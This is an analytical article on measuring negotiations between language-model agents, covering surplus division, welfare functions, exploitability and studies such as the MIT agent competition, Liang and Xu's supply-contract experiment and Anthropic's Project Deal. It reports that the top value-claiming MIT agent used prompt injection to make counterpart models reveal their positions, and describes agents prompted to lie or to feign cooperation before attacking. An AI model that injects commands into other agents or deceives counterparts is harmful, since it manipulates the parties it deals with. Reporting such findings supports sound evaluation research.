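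## Negotiations between language-model agents

An ultimatum game allows one offer and one answer. In a negotiation, agents exchange several offers, usually with messages in ordinary language, and may bargain over terms besides the price. A tester can separately record whether the agents made a deal, how much surplus it created, and how they divided that surplus.

Some benchmarks do not measure how agents divide the surplus. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) measure how often agents agree, how many turns they take, whether they are truthful about their valuations, and an efficiency ratio. The ratio is the sum of the agents' valuations of the outcome divided by the highest possible sum. Like the efficiency scores described earlier, it does not depend on the agreed price. For tasks that allocate several goods, Albayaydh and Zhao also define *envy-freeness*,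 which means that no agent would prefer another's share. That test can detect a lopsided division, but the agents completed the three-party allocation task in only 4.2% of trials, too few to be usable.

An agent's deal rate can also differ from the share of the available surplus it realises. An agent that closes nine sales with a surplus of 5 each and loses one with a surplus of 50 has a deal rate of 90% but realises only 47% of the available surplus. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), which studies sales of a single good, reports results separately for surpluses of up to 15, between 15 and 35, and above 35.

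### Warm and dominant agents in a competition

Researchers at MIT had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then bargained with each other in about 120,000 negotiations (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions.

Each agent negotiated with every other agent in three scenarios. One was the sale of a chair, where a higher price helps the seller exactly as much as it hurts the buyer. The others, a tenancy and a job offer, covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on the issues that mattered less to them. Negotiation researchers call such cases *integrative*.

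A second model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. The table shows the implied differences between an agent rated 0 and one rated 100, based on Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates for the integrative scenarios. A closed deal was worth about 4,300 points in total, and the agents scored about 1,800 each.

| | Warmth, from 0 to 100 | Dominance, from 0 to 100 |
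|---|---|---|
| Share of negotiations ending in a deal | Rises from 57% to 73% | No significant change |
| Total points, all negotiations | +547 | No significant change |
| Agent's own points, all negotiations | +259 | No significant change |
| Total points, closed deals only | No significant change | −11 |
| Agent's own points, closed deals only | −61 | +41 |

A ranking by total points would put warm agents first and show no difference between dominant and submissive ones. Looking only at closed deals would hardly change this, because 11 points is about a quarter of 1% of the total. In those same deals, however, a highly dominant agent took 41 more points for itself. Since the total did not grow, those points came from its counterpart. (The estimates for own points and total points come from samples of different sizes, so they cannot be subtracted exactly.)

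These effects are small. Forty-one points is about 2% of what an agent usually earned, and the two ratings together explain less than 1% of the variation between negotiations. In the sale of the chair, neither rating had a significant effect on how much an agent claimed, whether or not failed negotiations were counted. According to the paper's summary, warm agents claimed less from a deal and dominant agents claimed more, but the evidence comes from the integrative scenarios.

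Warm agents took less from each deal but earned more overall because they closed more deals. This advantage depends on counterparts sometimes walking away. If every counterpart were compliant, a warm agent would gain nothing from avoiding failed deals and would still claim less from each deal. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. He thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating even with a cold or disrespectful partner.

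The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, putting commands into its messages that the other model may follow as if they were its own instructions. The commands got counterparts to reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever a counterpart then proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept them. Its counterparts' satisfaction ratings put it in the bottom 4%.

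A counterpart's satisfaction is not a reliable measure of how the value was divided. The agent with the best combined results ranked in the 99th percentile for total value, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It was instructed to prepare thoroughly by reasoning through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities, and to keep that reasoning hidden.

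The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later published a larger version of the study. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that it covered 182,812 negotiations between agents written by 286 people. Walsh's press release for MIT Sloan, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, says that warm agents consistently outperform cold, ruthless ones. This fits the overall results above but leaves out what happened within closed deals. The release does mention that aggressive agents sometimes secured strong terms, though they were more likely to end up without a deal. In the earlier data, dominance had no measurable effect on whether agents reached a deal, while coldness reduced the chance. The two accounts are compatible if the aggressive agents were also cold. For example, one participant's agent, which was instructed to lie and manipulate in the style of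 Donald Trump, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth.

### Nearly the same surplus, very different shares

Researchers can more easily measure who gains from a negotiation when they know exactly what every possible deal is worth. Liang and Xu used a supply contract with this property, in which a seller makes goods for 30 each and a buyer resells them for 60. The two bargain over a quantity, which determines how much surplus they create, and a total payment, which divides it.

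Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 negotiations in all. In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The agents made a deal 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the available surplus.

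The strongest model from each company did even better on efficiency, and all three had nearly the same score.

| Model on both sides | Surplus realised | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.8% | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 98.7% | 91.4% | 8.6% |

The efficiency scores differ by less than 2 percentage points, while the buyer's share differs by more than 50 points. Someone choosing a model to sell on their behalf could not learn about the difference in the buyer's share from the efficiency scores.

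When Qwen3-Max negotiates with a copy of itself, it gets 91% as a buyer and 9% as a seller. Any model's shares in the two roles must average 50% when it plays against itself, so this lopsided split does not show that one agent is better at bargaining than the other. To find out which models take more from the others, Liang and Xu had the three models negotiate with each other in both roles. The table shows each model's average share against the other two. Qwen3-Max's share as a buyer and the averages in the last column are calculated from their results.

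| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60.2% | 27.3% | 43.7% |

All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in a deal, and each pair of models realised more than 95% of the surplus. Buyers had an advantage, but averaged over both roles, Gemini 3 Pro still had a moderate advantage. It split the surplus almost evenly with a copy of itself because both made equally aggressive opening demands. The same demands got it a larger share against models that answered with softer counteroffers.

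Liang and Xu also compare the division with the game's theoretical equilibrium, the outcome that fully rational players would reach if they drew correct conclusions from each other's offers. In that equilibrium, the division depends mostly on patience, because an impatient agent loses more from each rejection and so should settle for less. A patient agent valued a deal in the next round at 90% of a deal now, and an impatient one at 40%. The researchers told both agents how much value each would lose by waiting.

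| Who is patient | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Seller only | About 13% | 40.2% |
| Buyer only | About 91% | 70.9% |

The models' splits shifted in the direction theory predicts but stayed much closer to even. In the first row, the seller got about 60%, which is 10 percentage points more than half but 27 less than its stronger position would have earned in equilibrium. Comparing results with the equilibrium helps to show whether an agent got more than its position can explain, which a comparison with an even split cannot do. It also shows what the owner of a patient agent loses if the agent tends towards even splits. The equilibrium is not a standard of fairness, since it gives more to the more patient side.

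Patience accounted for 90% of the differences in division that the experimental conditions could explain, and model strength accounted for 8%. For efficiency, patience accounted for 7% and model strength for 66%. Recording only efficiency would therefore hide the factor that mattered most for the division. Since the stated patience came from the prompt, an owner could also instruct an agent to act more patient than the owner is.

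Some agents accepted contracts that would lose them money, which even a compliant partner has no reason to do. Their instructions were to reject such contracts, but the weakest model from each company was involved in them in 19.2% of negotiations on average. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and zero for the three strongest models.

These losses barely affect efficiency scores. About 6.5% of all deals in the main experiment lost money for one side, but they lowered the efficiency score by only 0.56 points, because one side's loss was mostly the other side's gain. On average, these deals still created more than 90% of the possible surplus. If each had counted as a failure, they would have lowered the score by more than 6 points.

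Delay had a larger effect. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. If each round reduces the value of a deal by the amounts in the prompt, the models realised 66.2% of the surplus instead of 95.4%. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, since a round between two language models takes only seconds. The delay-adjusted figures don't measure how the surplus was divided. GPT-5.2 scores 76.9% and Qwen3-Max 50.8% because Qwen3-Max negotiated for longer.

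### When one side is stronger or better informed

Liang and Xu's experiment comes closest to a direct test of what a stronger agent takes from a weaker one. They paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5 mini and had each model play both roles.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 mini | 64.8% | 35.2% |
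| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 41.9% |

Averaged over both roles, the stronger model, GPT-5.2, got 58.6% of the surplus and the weaker one, GPT-5 mini, got 41.4%. Every negotiation between them ended in a deal. They realised 96.8% of the available surplus, against 96.1% when each model negotiated with itself, which is not a significant difference. Efficiency alone would therefore give an owner no reason to prefer either model. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out about 0.4 rounds longer than GPT-5 mini and earned an average profit of $931, compared with $680.

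A stronger model does not always take more than half of the surplus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) had buyers and sellers bargain over items without knowing the other side's limit, and matched each model with five opponents. OpenAI's o3 kept 44–50% of the surplus as a buyer, whether the most it could pay was low or high, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 42–48%. In this test, weaker models differed from stronger ones mainly in being less consistent. As a seller, for example, DeepSeek-V3 got about 55% on the cheapest items and 45% on the most expensive. The shares varied less than they did between companies in Liang and Xu's experiment, perhaps because the bargaining covered only a price.

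Information can shift the division of surplus more than model strength does. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) varied which side lacked information the other had. It reports the seller's advantage, the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's. Five models closed between 97.5% and 100% of their deals in every condition. When only the seller was fully informed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a seller's advantage of −0.41, so the buyer got about 70% of the surplus. When only the buyer was fully informed, the advantage turned positive, reaching +0.36 in one case.

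Game theory predicts that the better-informed side will do better, but in the experiment it did worse for all five models. An owner who gives an agent more information might therefore expect better terms and get worse ones, and the deal rate would not reveal this because it stays close to 100%.

### Self-interested offers among agents that accept any gain

Language models often realise most of the surplus by making offers that are easy to accept. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the models with people and with a purpose-built program that bargained much harder.

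Groups of three players traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours. Suppose Ana values blue chips at $0.90 and Omar values them at $0.20. If Omar gives Ana all ten of his blue chips, the trade creates a surplus of $7 however many green chips she pays. If she pays ten, she gains $4 and he gains $3. If she pays five, she gains $6.50 and he gains $0.50.

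The purpose-built program, a *Bayesian agent*, keeps a list of the values the other players might have and how likely each is. On its turn, it proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. When another player refuses, it rules out the values that would have made accepting worthwhile. It accepts any trade that leaves it better off.

The researchers recruited 216 people and gave the programs the same starting chips and values as the human groups. They measured each group's total gain as a share of the highest total possible without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. The Bayesian agents reached 74–80%, people and GPT-4o 54–69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42–45%.

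The Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they offered, and others often refused. A refusal used up only one of nine turns and gave the agents information for their next proposal, so a high refusal rate could occur together with the highest total surplus. This could not happen in a single ultimatum game. The agents also accepted any gain, however small, so they resembled the takers in the earlier tournament, who reach deals with each other easily.

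People and GPT-4o had similar totals but traded differently. People mostly proposed trading roughly equal numbers of chips, and had fewer proposals accepted than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes at a loss, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted.

Qian and colleagues warn that more extractive partners could exploit this habit, but their experiment does not test this possibility. People played only with people, and each type of program played only with its own type. The figures therefore compare how much surplus each type of group created, not how much a Bayesian agent would take from GPT-4o. Such an agent would probably accept GPT-4o's generous offers while making much less generous ones itself. Both language models date from 2024, and the two newer ones the researchers tried could not reliably propose valid trades.

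### Project Deal

Most of these experiments use invented goods whose values the researchers assign. In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude models trade things people actually owned, and described the results in *Project Deal* (2026). Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

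The agents traded in four copies of the market. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees met afterward to exchange the goods. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for items including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

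| Result | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price as a seller, same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price as a buyer, same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price effects are 12–13% of the average sale price of $20.05; the median price was $12. The same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Opus agents sold at an average price of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably in part because the two averages cover different items.

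The prices show that the stronger model got its owner a better deal, but not how much surplus there was. Suppose the seller of the bike would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. At $38 the seller gets $8 of a $50 surplus, and at $65 the seller gets $35. If the buyer would have paid only $66, the seller gets $35 of a $36 surplus at $65. Anthropic's interviews recorded asking prices and minimum prices, but what people say in an interview of less than ten minutes may differ from what they would really accept.

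The two extra deals per person don't settle the question of surplus, because an Opus agent in the mixed markets might have created a trade that would not otherwise have happened, or it might have reached a seller before a Haiku agent did. Anthropic also notes that the agents' trades were not random. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimated price effects may overstate its bargaining advantage.

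The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. These averages are weak evidence that people thought each deal was fair, because ratings on opposite sides of 4 can cancel out. If the ends of the scale stood for the seller and the buyer, this would happen to an agent that got too much in both roles.

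Participants also ranked the four sets of trades made for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference is too small to rule out chance, but with so few people the test could have missed a real preference for Opus.

In Project Deal, asking an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for much higher prices in their interviews. After accounting for those asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not significant. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the MIT competition, where a highly dominant agent earned about 2% more per closed deal, or about 40 cents on an average Project Deal sale. With 69 people, Project Deal was far too small to detect an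 effect of that size, whereas the competition had tens of thousands of closed deals.

The participants were all volunteers from the company that made the models, and at least one did not want colleagues to see him as a haggler. More capable models have since superseded both Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so the dollar amounts are weak evidence about current agents. The direction of the effect is better supported, because GPT-5.2 also took more than its smaller relative in Liang and Xu's experiment. But they argue that the result does not hold between models from different companies, since Qwen3-Max was highly capable and still the weakest seller of the three.

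### Agents that already negotiate with suppliers

Companies have begun to use automated negotiators for contracts too small for a person to negotiate individually. Vaccaro and colleagues report that in 2022 Walmart began using a platform from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts. Liang and Xu, citing the vendors' websites, write that Walmart has deployed Pactum's agents across thousands of suppliers, and that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. Both papers mention these systems as examples of adoption and give no evidence on how much surplus the deals created or how the parties divided it.

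A buyer's reported savings do not show whether a negotiation created surplus or only shifted it from the supplier. Suppose a supplier charges 100 and an agent negotiates the price down to 95. If nothing else changes, the buyer gains 5, the supplier loses 5, and the new contract creates no additional surplus. If the agent also offers faster payment, which costs the buyer 1 and is worth 3 to the supplier, the buyer gains 4, the supplier loses 2, and the contract creates an additional surplus of 2. The buyer could report a saving of 5% in both cases.

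In both cases the supplier may accept because losing the contract would be worse. A small supplier with few other customers is close to a compliant partner, so an agent that negotiates with thousands of such suppliers could have a very high deal rate. Telling the two cases apart would require information about the suppliers' costs and alternatives, which a buyer usually doesn't have.

The person who wrote the prompt-injection agent in the MIT competition reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation systems to major corporations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such techniques may already be influencing commercial systems, but they don't present an example of one in use.

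## Scores that register division and exploitability

A *welfare function* combines everyone's payoffs into one number, which a tester can use to rank outcomes. Total surplus is a welfare function, and it gives (99, 1) and (50, 50) the same score of 100. Two other common welfare functions give these deals different scores. The *egalitarian* score is the smaller of the two gains, and the *Nash product* is the two gains multiplied together. Both measure gains from the disagreement point, which is (0, 0) here.

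| Welfare function | (99, 1) | (50, 50) | No deal | (99, 1) as a share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Egalitarian (smaller gain) | 1 | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| Nash product | 99 | 2,500 | 0 | 4% |
| Square root of the Nash product | 9.95 | 50 | 0 | 20% |

Taking the square root of the product does not change how deals rank, but it can change how agents rank when a tester averages over many games. Suppose one pair always agrees on 99/1, while another splits evenly in one game out of ten and fails to agree in the rest. If an even split scores 100%, the first pair averages 4% on the product and the second averages 10%. With the square root, the first pair's average rises to 20% and the second's stays at 10%.

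### What the scores assume

The functions differ in whether they need Ana's and Omar's utilities to be on a common scale. If we multiply Omar's utilities by 10, the two deals have Nash products of 990 and 25,000, so 99/1 still gets 4% of the best score. The total now ranks the deals differently, as an earlier example showed. The egalitarian score would now favour about 91 units for Ana and 9 for Omar, since 9 units count as 91 for him. As Stastny and colleagues explain, people who think utilities can't be compared across persons usually want a function whose ranking of deals doesn't change when one person's utilities are rescaled. Of these three functions, only the Nash product has that property.

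The Nash product depends heavily on the disagreement point, though. If Ana has another offer worth 98, the surplus is 2, and a 99/1 division gets the highest possible Nash score because it gives each of them a gain of 1. Someone who thinks Omar deserves more than 1 would have to object to the starting position, which is an input to the score.

The egalitarian score counts only the worse-off party's payoff, so it ranks (10, 10) above (9, 90). The total has the opposite flaw: it doesn't reflect how payoffs are divided, so it ranks (101, 0) above (50, 50).

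Applying the Nash product to the earlier tournament, with one taker, one accepter and one refuser, changes the ranking.

| | Taker | Accepter | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, refuser turns down 1 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Nash product, refuser turns down 1 | 51% | 76% | 75% |
| Efficiency, taker has learned to offer the refuser 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nash product, taker has learned to offer the refuser 40 | 75% | 76% | 99% |

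The refuser now loses almost nothing by turning down a 99/1 split, because accepting it would have earned only 4%. After the taker adapts, the refuser ranks first. But the taker and the accepter finish one point apart, even though the accepter gave the taker 99 units. Because a welfare function scores the pair together, it can show that a deal was lopsided but not which agent caused it.

### Fairness measures in negotiation benchmarks

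Researchers who test language models have started to report such measures next to efficiency. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) plots each agreement by the buyer's and seller's shares of the largest possible surplus. It counts a deal as efficient if the shares add up to nearly 1, and an efficient deal as fair if the product of the shares is at least 0.20. On the frontier, where the shares add up to exactly 1, a fair deal gives each side at least about 28%. Claude reached efficient deals 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%, but their rates for deals that were also fair were nearly equal, at 8.5% and 8.1%. About 60% of Claude's efficient deals were therefore too lopsided to count as fair, compared with 44% of GPT-5.4's.

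The choice of measure matters more when there are many parties. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) replicates an earlier study of group negotiations and reports the egalitarian score and the Nash product as well as the original total. The egalitarian score is meant to show whether a group is ignoring one agent's interests. If five of six parties get 24 units each and the sixth gets nothing, the total is 120, the same as if everyone got 20. The egalitarian score and the Nash product are both zero for the unequal split.

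Some papers turn the Nash product into a benchmark. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) reports the Nash product achieved as a fraction of the highest possible, as in the last column of the first table, and reports distance from the Pareto frontier separately. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) measures the straight-line distance between an agreement and the outcome with the highest Nash product. On that measure, a 99/1 deal is 69.3 units from (50, 50). No deal would be 70.7 units away, so a tester who extended the measure to failed negotiations would score the two almost the same, even though the deal gives Ana 99 and Omar 1.

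### Taking the best of several standards

People who build agents may disagree about which welfare function is right, a conflict that Stastny and colleagues call *normative disagreement*. In their example, two people want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach they get (4, 1), if both choose Stravinsky they get (2, 2), and if they choose differently they get nothing. Bach has the higher total and Stravinsky the higher egalitarian score. The Nash product is highest if they toss a coin, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

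They argue that some efficient outcomes are unreasonable by any standard. Their example is a game with efficient equilibria at (15, 10) and (1, 11). They require a welfare function to be *impartial*, meaning that swapping the players leaves the score unchanged, so (1, 11) must score the same as (11, 1). Both players do better at (15, 10) than at (11, 1), so no impartial function that rewards Pareto improvements can score (1, 11) above (15, 10).

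This argument does not rule out a (99, 1) split. Swapping the players gives (1, 99), and moving from either split to (50, 50) makes one player worse off. The total, which is impartial between the players, is 100 in all three cases.

To measure cooperation without choosing one standard, Stastny and colleagues take a set of welfare functions and give each outcome its best result from any of them. For each function w in the set, they calculate

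[w(outcome) − w(failure to cooperate)] / [highest possible w − w(failure to cooperate)]

and the *normalised score* is the largest of these fractions. With one set of agents, they used the total and an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the gap between the players' recent rewards.

If the penalty equals the whole gap between the two shares, a single 99/1 deal scores 100 − 98 = 2 out of 100 on the inequity-averse function. It scores 100 out of 100 on the total, so its normalised score is 100%. The same happens with any set that includes the total. A set containing only the egalitarian score and the Nash product would give the deal 4%.

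The normalised score does give the (1, 11) outcome a low score of 48%, because its total is 12 out of 25. Stastny and colleagues designed the score to detect failures to coordinate, and for that purpose it makes sense to accept any outcome that someone could reasonably defend. Using the smallest fraction instead of the largest would give 99/1 splits a low score, but it would also lower the scores of good outcomes. With the total and the egalitarian score in the set, Bach would get 50% and Stravinsky 80%, even though each is the best outcome by one of the two standards.

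### Flexible agents

Stastny and colleagues used the normalised score to compare agents trained together with agents trained separately. Some agents used a form of tit for tat in which each learned to maximise one welfare function and switched to punishment when it detected defection. When separately trained agents had different welfare functions, cooperation often broke down. In one game, an agent sometimes punished a partner that was trying to follow a different impartial welfare function, because it mistook this for defection.

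They then built agents that accept several welfare functions. If such an agent detects that its partner is following a different welfare function, it picks again at random from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that no function in the set explains. They tested these agents in a game where two players collect coins on a grid. Some coins can be collected only if both players arrive together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Always collecting these coins gives the highest total payoff, but under a welfare function that values equality, the player who benefits less may sometimes take a coin alone.

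Two inflexible agents scored 0.12 when the first followed the total and the second followed the inequity-averse function. The score rose to 0.69 when only the second agent was flexible, and to 0.91 when only the first was. When the agents swapped standards, they scored 0.92 even though both were inflexible, so disagreement over the standard does not always cause failure.

A partner can take advantage of an agent's flexibility. Suppose Ana prefers Bach but will also accept Stravinsky, and Omar insists on Stravinsky. They get (2, 2) every time. If both were flexible and settled on each concert equally often, Ana would average 3 and Omar 1.5, so his insistence lowers her average by 1 and raises his by 0.5. The normalised score stays at 100%, because a function that gives enough weight to equality ranks (2, 2) first.

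Stastny and colleagues measured the gain in cooperation but gave a mathematical argument for the loss to exploitation. Suppose that "always Bach" and "always Stravinsky" are both equilibria, and that each player sticks to its favourite. Ana can get no more than the 2 she would get if both followed Omar's standard. If she could get more by playing her own strategy against his, she would have a reason to abandon "always Stravinsky", so it would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Omar can get no more than 1. They can therefore get at most (2, 1), which is worse than Stravinsky for Omar and worse than Bach for Ana. In the concert game, they get (0, 0).

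An agent that does better than this limit against stubborn partners must be willing to give way, and a partner who knows that can profit by being stubborn. This constrains how agents can be designed, whatever the training method. A developer who selects for cooperation with many kinds of partner should expect some exploitability, and a score that measures only cooperation will not show how much.

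### Measuring exploitability

One standard measure of exploitability is the most that any player could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. It is zero exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium. The measure is useful for finding unstable cooperation, but it can mislead in the ultimatum game. When an accepter plays another accepter, the proposer could gain 49 by offering 1 instead of 50, so the exploitability is 49. When a taker plays an accepter, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the exploitability is zero. The measure therefore detects an opportunity for exploitation but falls to zero once a player has taken it. To learn how exploitable the accepter is, a tester has to compare the accepter's earnings with each partner.

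The exploiter's gain can also differ from the victim's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points, from 3 to 5, while the cooperator loses 3.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) reports exploitability alongside a welfare score. It adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers fight over territories called supply centres. In this version, each power gains a point every year for each supply centre it holds and loses one for each military unit, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. Players therefore do best by disarming together, but a disarmed player is easy to invade.

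Each language model first played all seven powers, and its score was the seventh root of the product of the powers' points per year. GPT-4 scored highest, and only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat a program that moved at random.

Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one or two players with exploiters. An exploiter began by playing like the GPT-4 agent. Once the other players had ten or fewer units between them, or three game years had passed, it switched to a program trained to conquer territory in ordinary Diplomacy. Near the end of the game, or after capturing more than ten supply centres, it switched back and disarmed to collect points. They measured exploitability as how many more points the exploiter earned than the same power did when everyone played normally. With two exploiters, they used the gain of the less successful one.

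A single exploiter profited. The models kept disarming while a neighbour behaved aggressively, and still attributed peaceful motives to it after it had attacked. Two exploiters scored lower because they had to share what they captured. These models resembled accepters, doing well with copies of themselves and badly with a partner who took advantage. But the models are now old, and Mukobi and colleagues ran only one exploitation game for each set of exploiters, so the result is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about current systems.

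Later researchers have reused the game, but not always the second measure. *DSGBench* (2025), a collection of strategic games for language models, includes the game's rules. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had copies of a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, play the game in different languages and recorded average welfare, Nash welfare, failed orders and conflicts. The two welfare measures stayed fairly stable when players needed a translator, while failed orders and conflicts varied more. The study was about translation and didn't need an exploiter, but anyone who used these four measures to choose an agent would miss the weakness that Mukobi and colleagues found.

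A scripted exploiter can also miss weaknesses, because it tries only one plan. Mukobi and colleagues found that simply prompting a language model to exploit the others worked much less well than their combined program. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains exploiters against the agent being tested. It finds that ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models greedy in social dilemmas. A method that rewards agents for influencing their partners' behavior produced agents that cooperated with cooperators, punished defectors and resisted even the trained exploiters.

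The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists properties, drawn from a 2025 workshop, that may predict how interactions between agents turn out. It has separate entries for "Pareto improvements" and "Exploitability". The first covers whether an agent actively looks for Pareto improvements. The second covers how easily others can exploit the agent and whether it protects itself or penalizes those who try. An accepter could do well on the first and badly on the second. The list has no separate entry for how much an agent takes from a partner who does not resist, although its entries on altruism and coercion come close to covering this.

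### A test with three partners

A test that combines these pieces can separate the taker, the accepter and the refuser. A tester pairs each agent with one partner of each kind, has them play both roles, and records both sides' earnings. The table shows average earnings per game once the takers have learned the least that each partner will accept.

| Agent tested | With a taker | With an accepter | With a refuser |
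|---|---|---|---|
| **Taker** | 50, partner 50 | 74.5, partner 25.5 | 55, partner 45 |
| **Accepter** | 25.5, partner 74.5 | 50, partner 50 | 50, partner 50 |
| **Refuser** | 45, partner 55 | 50, partner 50 | 50, partner 50 |

Every pair earns a total of 100, so every efficiency score is 100%. The middle column shows that the taker exploits a partner that cannot protect itself, earning 74.5. The first column shows that the accepter is exploitable, since it earns 24.5 less with a taker than with another accepter, while the refuser loses only 5.

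The test also detects greedy refusal. An agent that offers 50 but rejects anything under 90 would look like a refuser until its partner adapted. A taker would learn to offer it 90, and the agent would then average 70 across the two roles while its partner averaged 30.

The accepter in the panel exposes a taker only if the taker knows it is facing an accepter. A self-interested agent that cannot tell partners apart may offer everyone 40 out of caution. The tester should therefore also run a version in which the partner cannot refuse and the agent knows it. An agent that offers 45 in both versions is not sharing because of the threat of refusal. If the offer drops from 45 to 5 when the partner cannot refuse, the agent's sharing does depend on that threat, and its owner should expect it to take most of the surplus from partners with no alternatives.

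The tester should let partners adapt before scoring a refusal, because a refusal deserves credit only if it can lead to better offers. In the first round, a refuser facing a taker gets nothing when the taker proposes, so it averages 25 over the two roles, slightly less than the accepter's 25.5. Its average rises to 45 only after the taker improves its offer. A tester can report early and late rounds separately to show how much the refuser lost at first and how much it gained later.

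An agent's earnings alone do not show why it made concessions. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports several outcome measures for negotiating models, including distance from the Pareto frontier, but notes that these cannot distinguish strategic use of knowledge about a partner from general accommodation. The paper therefore extracts a model's beliefs about its partner from its written reasoning and checks whether the model's next offer moves towards what it thinks the partner wants. Combined with the agent's earnings, this check could show whether the agent conceded on minor issues to win something in return or simply gave things away.

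### Objections to the test

Using 50/50 as the reference point assumes a particular view of fairness. Baumann notes that one agent may consider the Nash solution fair while another prefers the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose Ana and Omar share 100 units, but Omar can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ana 66.7 and Omar 33.3, which is two-thirds of the most each could have got. An agent in Ana's position that followed the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would look somewhat greedy to a tester who used the Nash solution.

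Recording both parties' earnings doesn't settle this disagreement about what counts as a fair split, but it lets readers judge for themselves. A tester has to choose a fairness rule only when setting a pass mark or combining the results into one number. Even then, a 99/1 split between two people with equal claims and no other options would be unfair under most plausible rules.

The results also depend on the chosen partners. Baumann points out that no agent can reach a cooperative outcome with a partner who always defects. Reporting each pairing separately at least prevents the mix of partners from determining the ranking, as the mix did for efficiency scores in the tournament. But developers could tune an agent to the three known partners.

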